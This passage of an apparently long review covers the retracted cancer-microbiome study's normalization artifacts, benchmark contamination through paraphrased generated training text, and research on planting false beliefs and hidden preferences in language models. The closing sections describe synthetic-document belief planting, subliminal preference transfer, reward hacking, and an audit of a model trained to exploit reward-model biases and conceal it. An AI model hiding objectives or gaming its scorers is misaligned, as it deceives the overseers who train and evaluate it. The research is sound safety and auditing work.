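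Giving the program a label is risky when the label is correlated with a technical variable. Suppose centre 1 handled almost only healthy tissue and centre 2 almost only tumours, and values from centre 2 are 2 units higher for purely technical reasons. The program has to split this gap into a centre effect and a tumour effect, and almost any two numbers that add up to 2 fit the data. By chance, it may estimate +3 for the centre and −1 for tumours. It then subtracts 3 from every value at centre 2, which leaves the tumours 1 unit below the healthy tissue, although the two do not differ.

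Tonkin-Hill showed the problem by simulating 200 samples in four batches, with two made-up diseases that had no effect on the microbes. When he assigned the diseases at random, SNM removed the batch effects and added no obvious pattern. When he made one disease much more common in some batches, the samples grouped by disease after normalization. He gave SNM the disease label, so the simulation is closer to the tumour-versus-healthy comparison than to the comparison between cancer types.

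### One value for 71 tumours

Of the 17,625 samples, 17,624 contained no reads of *Hepandensovirus*, including all 79 adrenocortical samples. The remaining sample contained two reads. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A rule that classifies every sample at or below this value as adrenocortical finds 90% of these cancers and wrongly flags about 0.4% of the other samples. This rule alone has an AUC of about 0.95.

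This explains why *Hepandensovirus* was the classifier's top feature, with an importance score of 9,431 compared with 973 for the next microbe. Poore and colleagues replied that the difference in the normalized values, about 0.006, was not significant. But the classifier's decision trees can split between 3.079 and 3.085 as easily as between 3 and 300. The training program also copied samples of the rare cancers, up to about 230 times for adrenocortical carcinoma. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer think this may have made the artificial difference more prominent.

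The same thing happened with head and neck cancer. None of the 906 samples contained reads of *Mulikevirus*, yet it was the top feature for separating tumours from healthy tissue. After normalization, 61 of the 70 healthy samples had one of three values, and the vast majority of the 693 tumours had higher values.

Gihawi and colleagues write that they do not know exactly where the normalization went wrong. Correcting for the sequencing centre alone would not separate adrenocortical carcinoma from the other cancers that only North Carolina sequenced. Aaron Thomason, a reader, offered one lead in a comment on Retraction Watch. According to his scripts, Poore and colleagues' code had marked 191 genera for removal because they had too few reads, but 58 of them, including *Hepandensovirus*, stayed in the table.

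### Classifiers trained on nothing

Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well the classifiers would do with no microbial information at all:

1. They kept only genera found in fewer than 50 samples and removed every sample that contained any of them. This left a table of 16,567 samples and 170 genera in which every count was zero.
2. They replaced each zero with the normalized value for the same sample and genus. The normalized data they used, the most strictly cleaned version, included 66 of the 170 genera.
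3. They kept only the 12,803 primary tumours.
4. They ran Poore and colleagues' original code to train a classifier for each of 32 cancer types against all the others.

No classifier could do better than guessing on the original zeros. With the normalized values, the median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity, the share of other cancers correctly rejected, was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the AUC equaled or exceeded that of the published classifier.

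Many of these classifiers would still make poor diagnostic tests. If 128 of the 12,803 tumours were of one type, a classifier with the median figures would find 120 of them and wrongly flag about 1,270 others. But the classifiers could reach those figures only if the normalized values contained information about cancer type, and none of that information came from the 66 microbes. It could have come from the total number of reads in each sample, the centre or hospital, or the way the program adjusted for them.

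The experiment shows that a high score on the normalized data is not evidence of a real signal in the other genera, because the same code produces similar scores when there is no signal. It does not rule out such a signal.

Even so, the feature ranking correctly identified a feature the classifier depended on, and the *Hepandensovirus* column did separate adrenocortical carcinoma from other cancers. But after normalization, the column reflected how the program had processed each sample rather than how much of the virus the sample contained. SHAP would also have credited this column. Testing on held-out samples could not reveal the mistake, because Poore and colleagues had normalized all the samples together, which gave the test tumours the same artificial values. Comparing the column with the raw counts reveals it immediately.

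### The defence and the retraction

Knight told MDedge that less than 1% of the microbial genomes in the database overlapped with human genomes and that removing them did not change the findings. Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, senior author on the all-zero experiment, replied that Knight was describing a different database and that the main one had never been public.

Knight also argued that his team could still tell cancer types apart without the disputed normalization. Poore and colleagues had trained classifiers directly on the critics' corrected counts for three cancers sequenced at Harvard Medical School. This avoids both errors, but the tumours came from different hospitals and different parts of the body. Bacteria from a hospital's air or reagents can get into its samples, so if a hospital supplies mostly one kind of cancer, a classifier could identify that cancer by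 the contamination.

Tonkin-Hill therefore used healthy tissue from the same patients' organs to subtract the microbes typical of each site, then corrected for the hospital. He had no healthy breast samples to compare, and the other two cancers, bladder and head and neck, were no longer visibly separate. When he extended the analysis to 16 cancer types, using the uncorrected counts, a classifier was right 6% of the time, about as often as picking a type at random. That figure is weak evidence because the published code appears to compare predictions stored in one order with true cancer types stored in another, which would give a score near chance whatever the classifier had learned. Tonkin-Hill calls the correction strict, and where a hospital supplied only one kind of cancer, correcting for the hospital also removes any real difference.

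In February 2024, Knight's group published a longer reanalysis in *Oncogene* and concluded that cancer-specific microbial signatures exist and do not depend on the method. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024, when it had 610 citations. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert reviewers examined both the criticisms and the replies and confirmed that some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction.

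### Studies built on the same data

By October 2023, more than a dozen other studies had used the data. One predicted breast cancer survival from 15 microbes, but its model included *Methanothermus*, which lives in deep-sea vents. Gihawi and colleagues found no reads from it in the tumours they re-analysed.

Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the normalized values to predict cancer patients' survival and drug response. After the *Nature* retraction, they repeated the work with an updated method, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew their paper (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

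A 2022 study of fungi in tumours by Narunsky-Haziza and colleagues used the same normalization on better-filtered counts. *Race-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (Coster, Margalit and colleagues, 2024) found that the filtering had largely fixed the inflated bacterial counts, although they were still 10 to 100 times higher than the critics' own. The normalization problem remained. The third most important feature for recognising prostate cancer was the fungus *Parastagonospora*, which had no reads in 665 of 666 samples and one read in the other.

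Coster and colleagues note that 332 of the 351 samples above a certain normalized value, or 95%, were tumours. This overstates how well the value separates tumours from healthy samples, because their figures imply that 90% of all the samples were tumours. The value was above the cut-off in 55% of tumours and 29% of healthy samples. The difference is modest, but there should have been none if the fungus was really absent.

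To study how fungi vary with patients' age, sex and race, Coster and colleagues replaced the normalization with 14 combinations of other methods and accepted a difference only if all 14 showed it. This protects against artifacts of any one method, but not against contamination already in the raw counts.

### What later studies find in tumours

Salzberg's group published a larger recount in September 2025, covering 5,734 samples and 25 cancer types. According to ecancer, the retracted paper had typically reported 56 times as many microbial reads as they found. They still found microbes with established links to cancer, such as papillomavirus in cervical tumours, *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach tumours and *Fusobacterium nucleatum* in tumours of the gut. For many other cancers, they found no association with a community of microbes. *Revisiting the cancer microbiome using PRISM* (2025) applied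 a different filtering program to RNA data from eight cancer types and also discarded most microbial reads as probable contamination or artefacts.

Another check compares the counts with results from a method that detects bacteria by sequencing a gene human chromosomes lack, so it is much less likely to mistake human DNA for bacterial DNA. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* (2026), a study of head and neck cancer, compared the mix of bacteria in mouth tumours from the atlas with the mix this method had found in the same team's earlier set of mouth tumours. The correlation was 0.73 when the team counted the atlas bacteria with a different program and −0.03 when they used the retracted paper's method.

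Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, give Poore's group more support. They compared that group's corrected counts with those of Salzberg's group. In 62% of the combinations of species and cancer type, the two sets of counts agreed significantly on where the species was present. For about 20 of the 24 cancer types, one group's profile of a cancer was closer to the other group's profile of that cancer than to its profiles of other cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing.

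The comparison rules out an artefact of one group's software, but both groups counted reads from largely the same samples. If a hospital's bacteria had contaminated its tumours, both groups would have found those bacteria. The groups could also agree and still be wrong. When Ma and colleagues compared the counts with the patients' clinical tests, both groups had detected papillomavirus well but had done poorly on *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. Only Salzberg's group had detected Epstein-Barr virus in stomach tumours.

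Ma and colleagues also looked for links between microbes and the kinds of cells in a tumour, then shuffled which sample had which microbes and looked again. Except in head and neck cancer, they often found about as many links in the shuffled data as in the real data.

Some researchers now try to recover whole bacterial genomes from tumour samples. *Recovering anaerobic bacterial genomes in saliva, tumour and blood* (2026), a study of prostate cancer, searched 2,176 sets of sequences and selected 247 samples with signs of six genera that earlier work had linked to aggressive disease. The researchers assembled bacterial genomes from these samples and estimate that the genomes are nearly complete. Such a genome is much stronger evidence of bacteria than a few matching reads, because neither a mislabelled stretch of human DNA nor an altered zero could produce one. But it does not show whether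 the bacteria lived in the tumour or entered the sample during surgery or in the laboratory.

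## Benchmark questions that return in generated training text

With language models, test questions can reach the training data through another model.

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most well-known benchmarks are public, so their questions and worked solutions end up in the web text that developers use for training. A developer may then have a trained model, the teacher, write exercises for a new one, the student. If asked for a school mathematics problem, the teacher may produce a benchmark question from its own training data with the names and word order changed. If the developer trains the student on this exercise and tests it on the benchmark, a correct answer may show only that the student has memorised the exercise. Test questions can enter the training data this way by accident, as SMOTE's near-copies of test patients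 can.

### Why word filters miss a paraphrase

Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. OpenAI treated a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters as contamination for GPT-4.

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each. She sells all but 15 of the rolls for 2 dollars apiece. How many dollars does she take in?" A teacher model might write: "Twelve trays, each holding eight rolls, come out of an oven. If fifteen rolls stay unsold and the others go at $2 each, what are the day's earnings?" The answer to both is (12 × 8 − 15) × 2 = 162. The two versions share no two consecutive words, so even a filter that looked for matching two-word sequences would miss the duplicate.

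Searching for shorter runs of matching text catches more paraphrases but also flags harmless text. For example, two unrelated algebra questions in one multiple-choice benchmark match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

### Training on a reworded test

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, measured how much training on paraphrased benchmark questions could raise a model's score. They had a strong language model reword the questions of three benchmarks, and reword them again whenever a filter flagged the result. Then they trained small open models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. The table shows the results for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

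| Benchmark | Content | Score before | Score after training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python programming problems | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 28.7% | 95.3% |

GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval at the time. Translation also worked. A model trained on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions and answer options scored 80.9%.

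These figures are a worst case because the training data covered the whole test and, for MMLU, the models went through it 16 times. Accidental leakage exposes models to much less test material. The experiment included no new questions, so it does not show how much the models learned about mathematics or programming.

To compare filters, Yang and colleagues mixed 100 pairs, each a question and its reworded or translated version, with 100 random pairs. They scored each filter by its F1, which is 1 if it flags every matching pair and nothing else, and 0 if it finds none. A search for shared runs of ten tokens scored 0 on every reworded or translated set. Filters based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, did better on English paraphrases. But one of these filters scored between 0 and 0.18 on Chinese translations, and another scored 0.11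 on reworded history questions. The most reliable method, which used embeddings to find the closest training items and then asked GPT-4 whether each was the same question, scored at least 0.94 on every set.

With this method, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model had written. One of the matching exercises is to sum all numbers from 1 to n. Any programming textbook might include it, so the match does not prove that the OpenAI model had memorised HumanEval.

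A sample of The Stack, a large collection of code from the web, contained matches too, with versions of 31 problems. The sample was 25 times as large as CodeAlpaca, so matches were about 17 times as frequent in CodeAlpaca. This is unsurprising because CodeAlpaca consists of short exercises like those in the test, but it shows why a small generated data set can matter as much as a large web collection.

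### The phi models and their developers' checks

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained Microsoft's programming model phi-1 on selected web code and on Python textbooks generated by GPT-3.5. After this stage, it solved 29% of the HumanEval benchmark. They then trained it on about 880,000 generated exercises that, like HumanEval problems, each described a function for the model to complete, and its score rose to 50.6%. StarCoder, an open model with 12 times as many parameters, scored 41.5% with its best prompt.

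Gunasekar and colleagues checked for leakage in three ways. One was a search for shared runs of 13 words, which flagged four HumanEval problems, all false alarms. Such a search can miss paraphrased problems.

Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team, with no access to the exercises, write 50 unusual new problems, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. The models ranked much as they had on HumanEval, which the researchers took as support for phi-1's score. But phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51% on the new problems, compared with 51% and 34% on HumanEval with StarCoder's ordinary prompt. GPT-4 gave partial credit, which may have narrowed the gap, and 50 problems is a small test. Still, the result only weakly supports a large lead over StarCoder.

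The most informative check was to delete exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, judged by embeddings and code structure, and retrain the model. Under a strict definition of resemblance, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises. The original phi-1 solved 58 of these, and StarCoder solved 41. Of the other 93 problems, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27. All of phi-1's lead therefore came from problems that resembled its exercises.

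With the 42,500 closest exercises deleted, the retrained model solved 53 of the 71 problems and 30 of the 93, or 83 in all, the same as before. When Gunasekar and colleagues used a looser definition and deleted 354,000 exercises, the total fell to 74, against 68 for StarCoder. They concluded that contamination did not explain the performance. The retraining shows that near-copies were not the main cause. But a lead of six problems in 164 could be chance, and deleting 40% of the exercises would probably have lowered the score even if none resembled the test. Still, a model with a twelfth of StarCoder's parameters did about as well, which is hard to explain by recall alone.

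The next model, phi-1.5, relied more heavily on generated text. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), its developers added roughly 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of textbook-like material on 20,000 topics. The only training text not generated by a model was 6 billion tokens of code.

### Copying a chatbot's style

In 2023, other developers trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such data, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's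 answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

On MMLU, HumanEval and a test of factual questions, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. More imitation data did not help, but a larger starting model did. Gudibande and colleagues explain that the imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. Raters who did not know the subject could easily miss this and credit the imitation model with knowledge it had not gained.

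Imitating a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the factual test, starting from ten questions in the test's own validation set, which developers use to check models during development. A student model trained on the generated examples came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The student may have learned the format, new facts or both, and some generated questions may also have overlapped with the test.

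### A school mathematics test with new questions

One way to separate recall from skill is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people were paid to write without help from any language model, matched to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Annotators shown four old questions and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was not harder for people.

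The table shows how many percentage points the models in each family lost on the new questions. A negative number means the model did better on them.

| Family | Models tested | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 | 0.9 |
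| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 | 0.6 |

For a model that solves about half the problems, the difference has a standard error of about two points, so a three-point loss in one model is weak evidence. Consistent losses within a model family are stronger evidence. All six phi models lost points, as did nine of the ten from Mistral.

Defenders of generated data also draw on these results. Phi-2's score fell from 56.6% to 50.4% on the new problems, but a model that had only memorised answers would have solved almost none of them. Llama 2, with more than 25 times as many parameters, scored 54.4%. Phi-2 had therefore learned a good deal of arithmetic reasoning, though its old score overstated its ability by about six points.

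The leading models lost almost no accuracy. Their developers may have screened the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the company's only one without a loss, and Mistral is unlikely to have screened the data for that model alone. A model that already solves nine problems in ten can also gain little by recalling answers.

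Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the GSM8K questions, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. Models that assigned higher probabilities also tended to lose more points on the new questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points although it did not assign the wording an especially high probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring taught Math-Shepherd the correct steps for GSM8K problems without showing it the questions. Developers can also inflate a score by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

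These models date from 2024 or earlier. The best already scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so a test of school arithmetic would reveal little about newer models.

### How developers screen generated text

Most developers still screen for benchmark questions by matching words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, reviewed what nine model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, disclosed about screening. Every method the developers described looked for shared text. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details.

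Developers of generated data sets often report very little overlap with benchmarks. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports that a word-overlap check confirmed contamination in 17 of 159.6 million generated documents, where the generator had copied GSM8K and MMLU questions word for word. The report concludes that its benchmark scores are trustworthy, but the check would have missed the paraphrased baker's question.

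*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) audited web text that models had rewritten as tutorials and other structured documents. In the worst case, 0.057% of the documents shared a run of ten words with a benchmark question. Because rewriting breaks up the runs of words that the filter looks for, a low count would be expected even if the original web pages contained benchmark questions. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes generated textbooks, acknowledges that its search for runs of 13 does not rule out paraphrased leakage.

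Some developers search more broadly for benchmark questions in generated text. *Optimsyn* (2026) combines exact matching, 5-gram matching and embeddings. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) searches for n-grams as short as six, which produces more false alarms. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) uses embeddings to compare generated course material with benchmarks, and reports that the closest matches covered topics anyone would study in the subject. This suggests that embeddings can show that two texts cover the same topic but not whether they ask the same question. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) tests the filters by planting exact copies, paraphrases, related problems and similar chains of reasoning in synthetic data.

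### When a similar exercise counts as a leak

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3, covering 1% of the text from the main training stage and all of the later, more specialised training sets. One of the later sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

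Reworded questions were more common. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training item as a duplicate if it posed the same task as a test question or a more general one, or supplied the idea needed to solve it. By this definition, every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

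The definition is broad, however. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. One such pair matches a question about zeros and ones in a string with an exercise on finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. A student that uses the second to solve the first has learned something useful, and no one would expect a word filter to remove the exercise. Ordinary paraphrases made up 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs.

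Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how much duplicates raise scores, using 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR reasoning benchmark. Its developers had generated each story from a tree of clues, so GPT-4 could write new stories from the same or slightly altered trees. The researchers made four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries, mixed these 500 stories into 10,000 training examples, and tested the models on the other 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 62.4%, compared with 51.0% for a version trained without the duplicates. The scores were 68.9% and 59.0% for Qwen3, and 74.7% and 63.3% for Qwen3.5.

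They call the dose realistic because they estimated that about four in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. But simple Python tasks are common on the web, and the Olmo data they searched contained no duplicates of MuSR. Stories of one kind also made up 5% of the training examples. That is a high concentration, though a developer who generates exercises in the style of a particular test could reach it. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 came from the version trained without duplicates getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

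The gains appeared on mysteries that had no duplicates, so new questions in an old style, such as those in GSM1k, can show whether a model is recalling answers but not whether it has practiced that type of question. Tests that generate fresh numbers for each use have the same weakness, because a student model that has learned the template will pass. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field and treating a gain on only one as a warning.

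In a related experiment, exact copies and duplicates of MuSR mysteries raised the score on that benchmark by about 20 points but did not change the score on a second set of detective stories. However, Olmo 3 scored close to guessing on the second set, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Reworded MBPP problems, by contrast, raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, although exact copies of the MBPP problems did not improve it.

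## Facts and preferences planted with generated text

Researchers use generated text to plant a false fact or an odd habit in a model. They call a model with a deliberately planted trait a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies of biology. Some researchers want to study the trait, and others want to test whether a tool that reads a model's internals can find it. Because they know what they planted, they can check the tool's answer. But the generated text can leave other marks in the model, and a tool may succeed by finding those marks.

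### Documents that assume a false fact

Finetuning means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. In synthetic document finetuning, that data set consists of documents written as if a false fact were true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
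2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each kind, write the documents and revise them.
3. Put a marker in front of each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model brings up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. Finetune the target model on the mixture of 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages.

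Researchers say that a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if the fact were true. To test how deep such beliefs go, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. They compared planting facts through generated documents with two methods that take less compute, stating the fact convincingly in the prompt and editing the model's weights.

They first checked whether the model used the fact in other tasks. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts planted with documents or prompts passed this test, while those planted by direct editing mostly failed. They then challenged the beliefs, for instance by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false, or by having a second model argue against the fact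 for four turns. Most beliefs planted with documents survived, but those from prompts often did not. In a test on another model, longer reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on generated text in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

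Slocum and colleagues also used probes to check whether the network represented the planted facts as true. An ordinary truth probe classified most of them as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the planted facts and missed only the most plausible ones. But the generated documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this difference. Its results therefore may not show that the model represented the facts it caught as false.

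Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief while a model repeated a claim. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In models finetuned on documents about one false fact, these words were rare when the model repeated that fact but common when it repeated other falsehoods.

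Finetuning on documents about a single falsehood also made these models worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general benchmarks did not fall. The researchers tested this by having each model complete the sentence "Is e real or fictional? It is", where e was a real name, a famous fictional one such as Hogwarts, or an invented one such as the Ondari River.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact, and then put new facts in the prompt. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs were easier to dislodge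 under pressure than beliefs planted one at a time. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the success rate but made it a less trustworthy measure, because the training had targeted it directly.

A planted belief may also fail to have the effect researchers want. Learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that planting beliefs with generated documents beforehand did not prevent this.

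### A preference passed on through numbers

In synthetic document finetuning, anyone who reads the training data can see the planted fact. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a preference from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

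1. Tell the teacher in its prompt that it loves a certain animal, such as wolves. Then ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Finetune the student, a copy of the same original model, on these answers. Its prompt does not mention wolves.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that name the animal.

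One model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before finetuning. When Nief and colleagues finetuned and tested it with its standard prompt, the share rose to as much as 50.4%. When they used a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%.

The size of the effect depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, the product of two narrow matrices whose width is called the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, which has 16 million entries, a rank-8 addition needs only 64,000. With the standard prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, the student mentioned wolves 20.8% of the time at rank 8 (the rank Cloud and colleagues had used for their open models), 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues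 trained the rank-32 student with this prompt but tested it without the prompt, the preference nearly disappeared, with wolves mentioned only 12.9% of the time.

Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it is a by-product of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model and with a different training algorithm. LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning in general, although it may be in the setting Nief and colleagues tested.

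#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and offered a mathematical explanation. In a toy example, a model has two weights, u and v, both 0. The numbers it writes depend on u + v, and its preference for wolves is u. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises u to 0.1, so u + v also becomes 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each to 0.05. This gives the student half the teacher's preference for wolves, although it has seen only numbers. If the student's preference were u − v, the same training would have left it at 0.

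The argument also works for larger networks. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small step d, and J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting network's outputs by Jd. A student with the same starting weights that takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs moves in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its step can be in any direction.

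This proof covers a single small step, and it assumes that the teacher got its preference from training. In many experiments, the preference comes only from a prompt, and the student takes many steps. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain these cases. It describes the prompt as having roughly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. The student then learns a similar vector during finetuning.

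Tang and colleagues tested whether a shared starting point is necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small research models that comes in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data, and OLMo, which has a different architecture. As controls, they trained students on numbers from teachers without a preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how much its preference grew in those cases.

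| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

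In every row, students exceeded the controls far more often than chance would explain, so a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. But sharing one makes a very large difference. The last column overstates the weaker effects because it leaves out the runs in which the student did not exceed the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary text.

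#### What the numbers carry

The preference could be hidden in the order of the numbers or in how often the teacher uses each one. To find out, Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began an answer with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In Pythia, much of the signal therefore came from the preference changing how often the teacher wrote each number.

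In earlier experiments with larger chat models, by contrast, shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its answers, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network that turns the preference into a scrambled pattern. Only a student with the same starting weights can trace that pattern back to the preference. The transfer between different models is evidence against a strict version of this theory.

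*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that another group found most of the signal in the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Hiding those tokens during training mostly stopped the transfer.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference for something similar to what the teacher prefers, rather than the same thing. The data also doesn't have to be numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that when the teacher answers a wide range of ordinary questions, preferences can pass between different model families even after filtering.

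A preference planted this way is even harder for a developer to detect than paraphrased benchmark questions, because a careful reader could recognise a paraphrase but nobody could see a fondness for wolves in a list of three-digit numbers. Someone who studied only the student model might conclude that it had formed the preference by itself.

### An audit for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues held a game in which teams of researchers searched a model for an objective that other researchers had hidden in it. Developers commonly use a second model, a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues made up a list of biases that reward models supposedly have, and trained their model, partly on generated documents, to exploit them. They also trained it not to admit this. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that outsiders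 could not recognise the behaviour from the model's answers, because the biases were fictional.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), inspecting the active features led teams to the objective.

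But the audit also used techniques that need no access to a model's internals, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a piece of raw text. These techniques could work unusually well on a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour, because it may write more documents like them.

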